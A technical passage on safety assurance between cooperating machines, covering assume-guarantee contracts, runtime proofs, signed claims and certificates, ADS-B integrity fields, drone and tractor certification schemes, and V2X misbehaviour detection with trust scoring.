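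Abadi and Lamport reject contracts that let a system violate its guarantee first and be excused by something its neighbour does later. The obvious contract for robot A, "A stays on its side throughout the run if B does", has this flaw, as does the matching contract for B. Suppose A drifts over the line at step 50 for no reason, and B swerves across at step 51 to avoid it. Neither robot has stayed on its side throughout the run, so both have satisfied their contracts.

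The better contract is "A is on its side at step t if B was on its side at every step up to t−1". The drift at step 50 violates this contract, because B had been on its own side up to step 49 and so A still had to be on its side. If both robots satisfy contracts of this type and start on their own sides, neither ever crosses the line.

To use this argument, the robots' makers have three things to show:

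- Both robots are on their own sides before they start. A warehouse controller could confirm this.
- Each robot can keep its promise for one more step using only old information. If a robot can drift sideways at up to 0.5 metres per second, it can move 5 centimetres between messages, so it has to steer early enough to stay at least that far from the line.
- A lost message doesn't release a robot from its promise. B may still be on its side even if A hasn't heard from it, so A has to stay on its own side, for instance by stopping there.

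The argument doesn't show that either robot will reach the end of the aisle. If each is guaranteed to move on once the other has, both can wait forever, like the two cars in *CoSafe*'s junction example. If each guarantee has a deadline, it can be broken at a particular moment. But then at least one robot must be able to meet its deadline without waiting for the other, so the designers need a rule about which goes first.

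Other researchers have used similar methods. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) breaks a circular dependency between two robot controllers by making each one's assumption hold for one step longer than the other's guarantee, and checks the first step separately. The AGREE tool, which *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) applies to aircraft, orders components to determine whose guarantees can support whose assumptions. Without that order, two components that each turn positive inputs into positive outputs could be used to justify each other.

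Real robots move continuously, so there isn't always a previous step. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, study systems that combine continuous movement with sudden changes. In a chain of such systems, each guarantee only has to hold while its assumption holds, but in a loop they require a stronger form of contract, which does the same job as the extra step.

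### Why ConSerts exclude loops

Fraunhofer IESE's software avoids the problem by requiring a graph without loops. It adds certificates one at a time, starting with those that have no demands, and rejects any certificate whose demands are not all matched by guarantees already in the graph. Two certificates that depend on each other can therefore never be added, since each would have to be added after the other. The user has to choose the order because the developers considered it too complex to work out automatically.

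This is the right default for ConSerts, because their true-or-false logic doesn't express that one promise outlasts another. Allowing loops would also not help the two robots. Because an unknown condition counts as unmet, each robot would wait for the other's guarantee and neither would give one. Something outside the loop, such as the warehouse controller, has to confirm that both robots are on their own sides before the loop can start safely.

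The restriction also excludes some pairs that contain no real loop, such as the trucks in the scheme where the leader brakes no harder than the worst-braking truck can. With one certificate per truck, each certificate has a demand that only the other can meet, so the software would reject both. If the follower's maker put the claim about the truck's braking ability in a separate certificate, the software could add that certificate first, then the leader's, then the rest of the follower's claims.

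The theorem of Kanno and colleagues suggests two remedies for real loops. The first is to make a worst-case assumption. Their graph has an arrow only where a neighbour could violate an assumption, and a leader cannot violate a follower's assumption that it may brake as hard as physics allows. Such an assumption can therefore break a loop, but the follower must keep a longer gap. The second is to treat all the machines in the loop as one system and design their controllers together. This avoids the extra caution, but it takes more computation and usually requires the companies to share more about their machines.

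### Four levels of work at runtime

Matching certificates moves only a small part of safety engineering from the office to the moment when machines meet. The 2014 survey by Trapp and Schneider distinguishes four levels, which Rushby interprets roughly as follows:

| Level | What the machines settle when they meet | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates at runtime | Each confirms that it is safe by itself, whatever the others do | A truck that always keeps the worst-case gap |
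| Safety cases at runtime | Whether each one's properties satisfy the other's assumptions | The leader's speed error and the follower's demand |
| Verification and validation at runtime | How to restrict or supervise a machine that doesn't meet another's assumption | A cap on the leader's braking |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment at runtime | Which new hazards the combination creates, and how to prevent them | The surgical laser and the anaesthesia machine |

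Authors draw the boundaries between levels differently. *DEIS* puts ConSerts at the first level, but by Rushby's definition they belong at the second, since they include assumptions about other systems.

In 2014, Trapp and Schneider considered only the first two levels feasible. Rushby argued in 2016 that the third was within reach, and in 2017 that the fourth was at least conceivable.

### Proving safety when machines connect

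Rushby's argument for the third level depends on theorem provers, programs that search for a proof that a statement is true or for a counterexample. When machines connect, they would exchange models of their behaviour, their assumptions and guarantees, and their safety arguments. A prover would look for assumptions that the other machine doesn't satisfy. If it found one, it would build a small piece of connecting software and prove that the software works. The software could be an adapter that converts units, a monitor that raises an alarm, or a wrapper that blocks dangerous commands.

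To build the connecting software, the prover starts with a template written by an engineer and looks for values to fill it in. Suppose the follower assumes that the leader never brakes harder than 6.5 m/s², but the leader's driver can request up to 9.81. The template is a wrapper that limits every request to some value c, and the leader has to keep at least 5 m/s² of braking. The search could go like this:

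1. The prover guesses c = 8 and looks for a request that breaks the follower's assumption. It finds a request for 7, which the wrapper would let through.
2. The same request would break the assumption for any c of 7 or more, so the prover rules out all those values at once.
3. It guesses c = 6. No request now leads to braking above 6.5, and more than 5 m/s² remains, so it accepts this value and has a proof that it works.

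The prover has to show that there is a value of c for which the assumption holds for all requests. Rushby points out that modern solvers often handle problems with thousands of variables in a fraction of a second, although the worst cases can take impractically long. Trucks can wait safely for an answer by keeping the worst-case gap until the proof is complete.

The models have to include failures as well as normal operation. In one of Rushby's medical examples, a pump gives a patient painkillers at the press of a button, and an app connects the pump to a sensor that detects an overdose. If the app blocks the button only when it detects danger, a lost connection removes the protection. If the pump needs the app's approval for every dose, a lost connection may leave the patient in pain but can't cause an overdose. A prover can distinguish the two designs only if its model includes lost connections.

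Later research has automated parts of this process. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives a method for calculating the contract of a combined system and removing the variables that only describe how the parts connect. The contracts are written in a restricted form of temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time.

Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, calculate what a missing component has to do, given a contract for the whole system and contracts for all the other parts. In simplified form, the result is:

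```
assumption = A_system ∩ G_neighbours
guarantee  = G_system ∩ A_neighbours
```

The missing component can rely on its neighbours' guarantees, but it has to keep their assumptions true as well as do its own job. A test of this used a simulated warehouse robot that has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its path. The missing component was the controller that sets the robot's speed and turning. The robot's perception system reports people's positions accurately only while the robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians per second, a limit that a description of the task alone would not include.

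A 27-billion-parameter language model had to supply the controller. None of the controllers it wrote passed the tests, so it chose from a menu of 384 designs. Twelve of these met the calculated requirement, and all twelve kept the worker safe even when the neighbouring components performed as badly as their contracts allowed. Of the 112 designs that met a requirement describing only the task, 88 were unsafe under those conditions.

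Ordinary tests didn't reveal the difference. One of the 88 unsafe designs stayed far enough from the worker in all 30 standard simulations. When the other components operated near their limits, it came too close in 6 of 22 runs and once passed within 0.14 metres.

The calculated requirement is also stricter than necessary, because it rejected at least 12 safe designs that the simpler one accepted. The language model also chose a safe design when Damera and colleagues described the neighbours' limits to it in ordinary words. The main benefit of the calculation is therefore that nobody has to remember every limit or update the list when a neighbour's contract changes.

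### Hazards that nobody listed

In the truck example, the prover correctly showed that capping the leader's braking at 6 m/s² protects the follower. But the leader may need to brake at 8 m/s² to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and the proof didn't cover this because nobody had included pedestrians in the requirement. The main objection to checking claims against one another is that it can miss hazards that none of the claims cover. The certificates for the laser and the anaesthesia machine could match perfectly, and the patient could still burn, if neither certificate covers the risk of the laser starting a fire in oxygen.

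The objection is correct for the first three levels. A proof covers only the properties in the requirement, so engineers still have to look in advance for hazards that arise from combining the machines, as the baler's manufacturer does for every tractor the baler might control. This works when they know which types of machine will be combined, even if they don't know the models.

Rushby proposes automating part of that search at the fourth level. Each machine would carry a simple model of what it can do to its surroundings, and an industry would maintain a shared model of how such effects cause harm. The laser's model would record that the laser is a source of energy, and the anaesthesia machine's model would record that the machine can produce a large flow of oxygen. The shared model would contain a rule that energy and a large flow of oxygen together can start a fire. When the devices connected,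 a solver would apply HAZOP's guidewords to the combined models, identify the fire hazard and pass it to the tools that build wrappers.

The models could be crude, because they would only need to show that a fire is possible, not when it would start. A solver would also consider rare combinations of events, which Rushby says human analysts tend to dismiss even though they cause many real failures. When a new type of accident happened, the industry would add it to the shared model, and every device that used the model would benefit.

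This answers part of the objection, because nobody has to have thought about lasers and anaesthesia machines together. With 100 types of device, there are 4,950 possible pairs but only 100 models to write. Somebody still has to record that lasers emit energy and that oxygen feeds fires, so a hazard stays hidden if it involves an effect missing from the models. Crude models are also likely to produce false alarms, since many harmless devices are sources of energy. Rushby suggested starting with medical devices, whose surroundings are relatively limited, and said in 2017 that he knew of nobody who had tried it.

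Language models could help fill the gaps, because they were trained on text about a wide range of physical effects and accidents. Several research groups have tested them on hazard analysis. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), on the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, cites 2025 studies of whether language models can carry out a HAZOP unaided and how well they assess the risks of products. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a way for a language model to check its own analysis when it uses STPA, the control-based method that researchers tried at the quarry.

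Language models are better suited to finding hazards than to deciding that none remain, because nothing proves that their lists are complete. Engineers could ask one to suggest effects for the shared model, check the suggestions and let a solver apply them whenever machines connect. A false suggestion would waste some checking time or make a machine unnecessarily cautious. An omission would make the machines less safe than before only if engineers had begun to rely on the language model and searched less carefully themselves. *The Competence Shadow* also cites research on this tendency, known as automation bias.

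## Sending a claim so that the receiver can trust its source

Once software has matched a guarantee to a demand, it still has to establish where the guarantee came from. A roadside transmitter could be imitating the leading truck, or the radio could have delivered a message that the leader sent before its wheel sensor broke. The follower's software therefore has to answer four questions about every claim:

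1. Who sent it?
2. Did anyone alter it on the way?
3. Is it fresh?
4. Was the sender entitled to make it?

A claim can pass three of these checks and fail the fourth. If someone records a genuine message and retransmits it a minute later, the message is unaltered and originally came from the right truck, but it is out of date. If an ordinary car requests right of way as an ambulance, the request may be genuine, unaltered and recent, but the car is not authorized to make it.

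### Signatures, certificates and revocation

A digital signature answers the first two questions. The leader's computer holds a secret number called a private key, and anyone may have the matching public key. The computer uses the private key to calculate a signature for each message, and the follower uses the public key to check that the signature fits that exact message. If someone changes the reported speed from 78 to 80 km/h on the way, the check fails. Nobody can produce a new signature without the private key.

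The follower also needs evidence that the public key belongs to a real truck. A security certificate, which is different from a ConSert, provides this evidence. In this short signed file, an authority confirms that the key belongs to an approved vehicle and states when the certificate expires and what its holder may do. The follower's maker installs the authority's public key at the factory, so the follower can check the certificate of a truck it has never encountered.

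Sometimes the authority has to cancel a certificate early, perhaps because a thief has copied the key. It then adds the certificate to a revocation list, and vehicles with the list reject it. A truck that has been out of network coverage may have an old list and so accept a cancelled certificate. Short-lived certificates limit how long this can happen. *CATS* (2025), a proposal for trust between cooperating vehicles, has vehicles sign their data with certificates valid for at most 24 hours, so a cancelled one stops working within a day even if no list arrives. Waiting for a certificate to expire is still far too slow when a wheel sensor breaks on the motorway, so the truck itself has to report the fault within seconds.

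### Old messages and old evidence

A time stamp lets the follower detect an out-of-date report, which the signature can't reveal because it remains valid. Suppose the leader is braking at 6.5 m/s² and its last report, of 80 km/h, reaches the follower one second late. By then the leader has slowed to 57 km/h and needs another 19 metres to stop, but the follower calculates 38 metres from the reported speed.

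The age is only as accurate as the two clocks. The follower in the platoon certificates requires a message delay below 300 milliseconds. If the leader's clock runs 100 milliseconds ahead of the follower's, a message that took 380 milliseconds appears to have taken 280, and the follower accepts it. Engineers therefore have to subtract the largest possible clock difference from the limit. If the clocks may differ by up to 100 milliseconds, the follower should reject any message that appears older than 200 milliseconds.

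A new message can also contain old evidence. This matters for remote attestation, in which a machine proves to another what software it is running, usually with a security chip that measures the software and signs the result. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of vehicles and roadside equipment, accepts such evidence only if the software passes the check and two margins are zero or more:

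```
response margin  = time available to decide − time the check takes
freshness margin = oldest evidence allowed − age of the evidence
```

The time available depends on the physical situation. In an illustrative case, a truck 60 metres from a junction asks a roadside unit for permission to cross. Travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 6 m/s², it needs 41 metres to stop, so it must have an answer within about 0.85 seconds. If the check takes 0.5 seconds, the response margin is 0.35 seconds. If the evidence about the truck's software is 12 seconds old and the limit is 10 seconds, the freshness margin is −2 seconds, so the unit refuses. The scheme has four possible outcomes instead of two, so a refusal comes with its reason. If the evidence was too old, the truck can send newer evidence, but that would not help if its software had failed the check.

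### Who may claim what

Engineers most easily overlook whether the sender is entitled to make a claim, because they can mistake a signature for proof that it is. If the leader signs the statement "my speed error is at most 2 km/h at ASIL D", the signature shows only that the leader made the statement. The follower also needs to confirm that somebody qualified approved it.

Two signatures can let the follower trust the source of the leader's claim. The body that approved the leader's ConSert or DDI signs the list of guarantees the leader may give, here errors of at most 2 km/h and at most 4 km/h. The leader signs each message stating which guarantee holds now. The follower accepts the message only if its guarantee is on the list. If the leader's software mistakenly offers 1 km/h, the follower rejects the message even though the leader's signature is genuine. The approving body can't sign the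 current guarantee itself because it isn't present when a sensor fails and the guarantee changes.

Existing standards include permissions of this type for the security system's own messages. The European telecommunications standard *TS 102 941 V1.2.1* (ETSI, 2018) defines separate permissions for issuing lists of trusted authorities, issuing revocation lists and requesting certificates. Without such limits, any vehicle with a valid key could declare nearby vehicles' certificates revoked.

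### A valid signature on a false claim

A claim can pass all four checks and still be false. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a compromised vehicle with valid credentials, or one with tampered sensors, can transmit a false position or speed that passes every cryptographic test. An uncompromised truck with a faulty sensor can do the same.

*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that shows how a genuine machine's claim about itself can become false. The target was a transport robot that can carry up to 250 kilograms. Laser scanners and a separate safety controller are supposed to stop it before it hits anything. The robot's Wi-Fi network and safety controller both had default passwords, so an attacker could download the controller's program, change it to ignore the scanners, and load it back.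 The robot would then still detect obstacles but no longer stop for them. The same method could disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the fault.

Suppose this robot had guaranteed its neighbours that it would stop for obstacles. After the attack, it would still have its private key and a valid certificate, and it would keep signing the guarantee. Remote attestation might reveal the change, but only if it covered the safety controller as well as the main computer. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* notes that small embedded devices often lack a dedicated security chip, although software-based alternatives exist. A receiver can also check a claim against its own observations, which requires different methods from establishing the source.

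### Road vehicles: strong proof of the sender

Certificates for V2X messages come from large credential systems. In the North American system, described in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, each vehicle signs its safety messages, and receivers verify the signature before acting on a message. *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (2026) explains that vehicles in the American, European and Chinese systems each receive an enrolment certificate as legal identification. Authorities issue separate authorization certificates. The standards have begun to adopt the certificate format of the American standard IEEE 1609.2 so that the systems can become compatible.

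Vehicles sign messages under temporary pseudonyms, which they change regularly to protect drivers' privacy. This complicates platooning, because when the leader changes its pseudonym, the follower has to either link the new certificate to the guarantee it has already accepted or treat the leader as an unknown vehicle and widen the gap. A detailed list of guarantees in the certificate could also make a rare truck recognisable under any pseudonym.

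The authority vouches that the vehicle belongs to the system and may send certain messages. It issues, renews and revokes certificates under a written policy. ISO/TC 204's *ITS cybersecurity controls*, from the international committee on intelligent transport systems, advises buyers to read that policy closely and to confirm that the provider can revoke certificates, for instance when a device misbehaves. Neither the certificate nor the policy shows how well the manufacturer built the speed sensor.

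Several proposals would add that information. *Trust assurance levels of cybercars* argues that an authentic message is not enough to prove trustworthiness without assurance about the sender and the integrity of its hardware and software. It defines levels of this assurance and proposes a framework for certifying them. *CATS* would put a trust metric into each short-lived certificate. When a vehicle's trust status changed, the authority would revoke the old certificates and send new ones. Owners could also take a vehicle to an approved station for inspection and testing, much as they do for a roadworthiness test.

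*A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the industry group 5G Automotive Association, takes an approach closer to guarantees and demands. It uses an actual trustworthiness level for outside data and a required level for the function that relies on that data. According to the association, the question of how far to trust the content of such data is largely unsolved.

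A general trust level would help the follower decide whether to use a truck's messages at all. The follower would still need a bound on the speed error to calculate how many extra metres of gap to leave, because it can't calculate that from a rating such as "highly trusted".

### Aircraft: graded claims without a signature

Aviation already has what the V2X proposals would add. Through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft determines its own position, usually by satellite, and broadcasts it to air traffic control and other aircraft. The broadcast includes several numbers that describe how far a receiver can rely on the position. *AC 20-165B* (2015), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines these numbers.

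| Field | What it states | US minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) | Error that the position stays within 95% of the time | 8: under 92.6 m |
| Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) | Radius that should contain the true position | 7: under 370.4 m |
| Source Integrity Level (SIL) | Probability that the true position is outside that radius without a warning, if the aircraft's equipment works | 3: at most 10⁻⁷ |
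| System Design Assurance (SDA) | Probability that faulty equipment sends false or misleading information | 2: at most 10⁻⁵ per hour |

The minimum values apply in airspace where the US requires ADS-B. The NIC scale runs from 0, meaning unknown, to 11, a radius under 7.5 metres. SIL and SDA share a scale of probabilities:

| Level | Probability | Worst effect the equipment is designed to support (SDA only) | Software and hardware design level (SDA only) |
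|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 10⁻³, or unknown | None, or unknown | None |
| 1 | At most 10⁻³ | Minor | D |
| 2 | At most 10⁻⁵ | Major | C |
| 3 | At most 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | B |

SDA probabilities are per hour. SIL probabilities may be per hour or per sample, and another field, the SIL supplement, indicates which.

A receiver needs both SIL and SDA. An aircraft that just meets the US minimum has an SIL probability of one in ten million, but that figure holds only if the avionics have no undetected faults. SDA covers those faults, and at level 2 their probability may be one in 100,000 per hour. If the SIL figure is also per hour, the two add up to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times the SIL figure alone. A drone that needed a total of at most 10⁻⁷ could not accept this aircraft's position as its only safeguard.

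SDA also deals with a problem that every maker of a providing system faces, which is not knowing how others will use its data. The FAA recognises that the installer of an ADS-B transmitter can't complete a hazard assessment without this knowledge. The installer therefore states the most serious type of failure the equipment was designed to support, and each user can compare that with its own hazard. Small aircraft don't get the lower reliability requirements that aviation rules otherwise allow them, because an airliner might be relying on their positions.

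The figures depend on checks made before the aircraft enters service. The position source's integrity output must pass formal qualification as part of an FAA equipment authorisation or design approval. Installers can sometimes reuse flight-test results from a similar aircraft, but only if the position source, the ADS-B unit and the connection between them are identical. If the aircraft has a data concentrator, a device that collects data from several sources, the installer must repeat the flight test even if the equipment is identical.

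The numbers also account for outside dependencies. If the position source uses satellites, SIL has to allow for a faulty satellite signal. A ConSert would express this dependency as a demand on the satellite service, whereas ADS-B includes the risk in one probability. This simplifies the receiver's task, but it can't tell whether two aircraft depend on the same satellites.

The regulations also limit the age of the information. The US rule, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* (eCFR), requires a moving aircraft to transmit its position at least once a second and within 2 seconds of measuring it. The aircraft must correct the position for any delay beyond 0.6 seconds by calculating how far it has moved. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft travels 150 metres during the 0.6 seconds that can go uncorrected.

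The quality fields may be older. An aircraft has 10 seconds to broadcast a change in SIL, SDA or accuracy, and 12 seconds for a change in NIC. At 250 metres per second, it travels 3 kilometres in 12 seconds, while other aircraft may still be relying on the old NIC radius. That delay may be acceptable between aircraft several kilometres apart, but it is too long for a truck following 16 metres behind another.

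The rule lists 19 items that every broadcast system must provide, including the aircraft's address and all the quality fields, but not a signature. Someone with a suitable transmitter could therefore broadcast data for an invented aircraft with the best possible integrity values, and nothing in the required items would show that it was false. Controllers can check ADS-B against radar, but a small drone may have no other source to check it against.

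### Drones: approving the data provider

ADS-B may soon affect which aircraft must give way. The FAA's proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight would sometimes require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists the exceptions: aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, those in class B and C controlled airspace, and those over the most densely populated areas.

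AOPA, which represents private pilots and aircraft owners, objects. It wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not the aircraft broadcasts, and it wants right of way to keep depending on manoeuvrability. The same dispute exists over whether road vehicles should be self-sufficient or cooperative. AOPA has the better safety argument, since a pilot can't reliably give way to a small drone that is hard to see from the cockpit. But its approach would require every drone to carry sensors that can detect an aircraft that sends nothing.

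Part 108 of the proposal covers drones and their operation, while Part 146 covers companies that support them with data. This support includes drone traffic management, in which operators share the volumes of airspace they plan to use and the system checks whether each drone stays inside its own. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* reports that drone operators would have to connect to an automated data service provider. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) adds that Part 146 creates a way to certify these providers.

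The FAA would thus approve the company that passes on the claims. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* quotes the FAA's reasoning that such flights are "predicated on the fidelity and assurance of the data". But a provider can accurately pass on a flight plan that is wrong because the operator entered the wrong altitude or the drone drifted in the wind. The drone and its operator therefore need assurance of their own, in addition to the provider's approval.

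None of this is in force. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late, and received more than 3,000 comments. In January 2026 it reopened the consultation on right of way and on the equipment that makes aircraft detectable. The final Part 108 rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA missed the legal deadline of 7 December and that the rule was still under review the next morning. Part 146 was also unpublished. Drone operators therefore can't yet design their safety cases around data providers approved under these rules.

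### Tractors: both machines prove conformity

Tractor Implement Management (TIM) combines a prior check by an outside body with proof of the sender. With it, a baler can control a tractor from another manufacturer. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an association of farm machinery makers, runs the scheme. AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* describes how a product gets its certificate and what happens in the field:

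1. The manufacturer builds and tries out the device with a development certificate.
2. An AEF test laboratory tests the device against the communication standard ISO 11783 and AEF's guidelines.
3. The laboratory or the manufacturer tests it again with its final software and production certificates.
4. When a tractor and an implement first connect, each checks the other's certificate. If both are valid, they exchange a shared key.
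5. Each time the farmer starts the combination, the machines check that key. Only if the check succeeds can the implement control the tractor.

The tractor and the baler must each prove to the other that it can be trusted, because the tractor carries out the baler's commands and the baler depends on the tractor to carry them out correctly.

AEF also checks the organisations that do the testing. It lists five independent laboratories that can perform its conformance test. According to the certificate for one of them, the German company DLG TestService, the laboratory is responsible for the technical results and AEF for the content of the test tool (AEF, 2025). Another organisation, ENAMA, audited the laboratory on AEF's behalf. AEF or ENAMA can suspend or withdraw the laboratory's recognition at any time if it breaks the requirements.

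The certificates list identification numbers for TIM functions. Because AEF signs the certificates, a manufacturer can't edit the list for an older machine that lacks the newer functions. AEF's *What's new?* explains that the older machine must instead ignore any function number it does not expect and continue with the others. This lets AEF add functions without replacing every tractor already in use. Ignoring an unknown function is safe as long as the machine then refuses to use it. A machine couldn't safely ignore an unknown safety condition, because it could then accept a guarantee whose conditions didn't hold.

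Farmers can buy such machines now. According to Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* (2020), by August 2020 the SDF Group had the first certified tractor, Krone had the first certified implement, and Kubota had certified both a tractor series and balers.

A TIM certificate is weaker evidence of safety than the procedure suggests. AEF requires products to meet safety standards, but its declaration for manufacturers makes them alone responsible for the safety of their products. AEF limits its role to providing a framework for compatibility. The certificate has no field like SDA, so the baler can't use it to check whether the tractor meets the AgPL d required near housing. The certificate also describes the device as it was when tested, so the baler can't use it to detect a sensor that has failed since then.

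### What the schemes have in common

| Scheme | What it vouches for | Who checks | What the receiver does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X certificates | The sender is enrolled and may send certain messages | Credential authorities | Verifies the signature before using the message | Whether the content is true; how well the sender was built |
| ADS-B quality fields | Position error, its integrity and the equipment's design level | The FAA, through equipment and installation approvals | Compares the values with what its use requires | Proof of who sent the message |
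| Drone data services (proposed US rules) | The provider is fit to supply data | The FAA | Connects to an approved provider | Whether the original flight data are right |
| Tractor Implement Management | The device follows the standard and AEF's guidelines | Recognised laboratories, partly the manufacturer | Accepts or sends commands after both certificates pass | A safety integrity level; the device's present condition |

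The claim in each scheme is narrow. For example, ADS-B has graded fields for an aircraft's position and velocity, but none for whether its pilot will turn left. The three existing schemes also use a fixed vocabulary (levels from 0 to 11, function numbers or a list of permissions), so a receiver never has to interpret a free-text description. In every scheme, an outside body examines something before the receiver relies on it, but it may examine only the communication and leave safety to the manufacturer.

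None of the schemes lets a machine state that its guarantee depends on a particular neighbour's guarantee. For example, an aircraft doesn't broadcast "my position is accurate to within 25 metres if the aircraft beside me is working". Stating such dependencies is the main thing ConSerts would add, and also the part least tried in practice.

The two trucks don't need it for a single claim about speed. Their makers could put an error bound and an integrity level in each message, as ADS-B does, sign the message under a V2X certificate, and have the follower reject any message whose level is not on the list approved for the leader. The harder part is finding a body to approve the list. AEF shows that competing manufacturers will pay for shared tests, since its members pay a yearly fee based on how many certificates they request. But the truck makers would need a body that examines the speed sensor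 itself, as the FAA does with position sources, because showing that the trucks exchange messages correctly does not limit the error in the speed they report.

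## Checking during operation whether a neighbour's claim is true

A truck with a faulty speed sensor can still sign its messages correctly, so the follower also has to check whether their content is true. V2X engineers call this misbehaviour detection. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) counts a station as misbehaving even if it sends false information because of a fault, and 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) covers both wilful and inadvertent bad data. At first the cause makes no difference to the follower, because a gap calculated from a wrong speed can be too short in either case.

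Vehicles can report suspicious messages to a central authority, but ETSI does not treat this as a real-time process, and a vehicle doesn't wait for the authority's decision. A truck 16 metres behind another therefore has to check the other truck's messages itself.

### What a receiver can compare a claim with

ETSI sorts the checks into five classes by what the receiver compares the message with. Each class misses a different type of error.

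| Compared with | Example of a suspicious message | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | An acceleration too high for that type of vehicle | False values that are physically possible |
| The sender's earlier messages | A change of heading that doesn't fit the reported rate of turn | An error that stays the same from one message to the next |
| A map or other local knowledge | A direction of travel that doesn't fit the road | Errors in the map, and false values that fit it |
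| The receiver's own sensors | A vehicle length that differs from the measured one | Anything the sensors can't observe |
| Other senders, or the same sender's other types of message | A warning of a sudden slowdown while cars just behind the sender are still doing over 30 km/h | Errors that the messages have in common |

Suppose the leader's reported speed falls from 80 to 60 km/h within a tenth of a second. The leader would have to brake at 56 m/s², more than five times what the tyres' grip allows, so the follower can reject the message. But this check would miss a reported speed that is always 4 km/h too high, because every value is plausible and consistent with the one before.

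*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses VeReMi, a public dataset of labelled messages for testing detectors. The dataset's false data include random positions, random speeds, delayed messages and positions shifted by a fixed amount. Random positions are easy to notice because they jump about. A fixed shift leaves the distance between successive positions correct, so the receiver needs a map or its own sensors to detect it.

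The follower's radar measures how fast the gap is changing. The follower adds its own speed to get an independent estimate of the leader's speed. Suppose this estimate can be wrong by up to 1.5 km/h in either direction. The leader guarantees that its reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high, so the report can exceed the estimate by up to 3.5 km/h even when the guarantee holds. If the follower raises an alarm only above that difference, it never rejects a true claim. But it can miss an error of up to 5 km/h, because its estimate may be 1.5 km/h too high.

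If the leader brakes at 6.5 m/s², a speed error of 5 km/h makes it stop 4.6 metres short of the calculated point, compared with 1.9 metres for an error of 2 km/h. A follower that relied on the radar check alone would therefore have to add 4.6 metres to its gap. The check can reveal a badly broken sensor, but the follower still needs the manufacturer's guarantee to keep that addition to 1.9 metres.

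### Reports about what the receiver can't see

A neighbour's report is most useful when it covers something hidden from the receiver, but the receiver's own sensors can't check it then. In the earlier example, a van's sensors cover the 15 metres of road before a corner, and a roadside camera reports that the next 15 metres are clear. The van can check the camera's reports only where the two views overlap. If the camera correctly reports a parked car in the first 15 metres, this is some evidence that it works, but not that it would detect a child standing in shadow around the corner.

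About a second later, the van can see the second stretch itself and check whether the report was true, but by then it has already acted on the report. The result still helps in judging the camera's next report, and if many vehicles pass the corner and share their results, they soon build a long record of the camera's accuracy. However, past accuracy may not predict current accuracy if, for example, dirt has since collected on the lens.

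If the camera reports no pedestrian, this is evidence of an empty road only where the camera could have seen one. A sender therefore has to report which area it can see as well as what it has detected. The van should treat any area outside that view as possibly occupied and slow down.

### Turning a record into a degree of trust

A common way to summarise a sender's record is Bayesian updating, in which a computer starts with an initial belief and revises it as evidence arrives. The belief here is about how often the sender's reports are correct. Two numbers describe it: α counts confirmed reports, and β counts contradicted ones. They define a curve called a Beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible reliability between 0 and 1 is. The curve's average is the trust score:

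```
trust = α / (α + β)
```

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose starting values. With α = 1 and β = 1, every reliability is equally plausible and trust is 0.5. An assessor's approval could justify a higher start.
2. As time passes, move both numbers part of the way back towards their starting values, because old evidence says less about the present.
3. Compare a new report with other evidence. Give the result a value v from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (confirmed) and a confidence c from 0 to 1, which reflects how reliable the comparison is.
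4. Add c·v to α and c·(1 − v) to β.

In the example below, every comparison has a confidence of 0.9, and the second step is left out to keep the numbers simple.

| Evidence so far | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 reports confirmed | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 confirmed, then 1 contradicted | 10 | 1.9 | 0.84 |
| The same, with contradictions counted five times | 10 | 5.5 | 0.65 |
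| The same again, then 10 more confirmed | 19 | 5.5 | 0.78 |

Many designs give contradictions extra weight so that a sender gains trust slowly and loses it fast. One example scheme from ETSI starts trust at 0.5 and subtracts much more for a bad message than it adds for a good one. ETSI suggests setting these amounts after intensive real-life experiments, so they are tuned rather than derived from probability theory.

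### Scoring senders and objects together

The van could check the camera's record because it eventually saw the road itself. Often, though, a system can only compare a sender's claim with those of other senders, which may also be wrong. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) addresses this with a multi-agent trust estimator (MATE). Vehicles and roadside sensors at a junction send lists of detected objects to a central computer, which keeps a trust score for each sender and each object. An object's score rises when a trusted sender reports it and falls when a sender that should have seen it doesn't report it. A sender's score rises when it reports trusted objects and falls when it misses them or reports doubtful ones.

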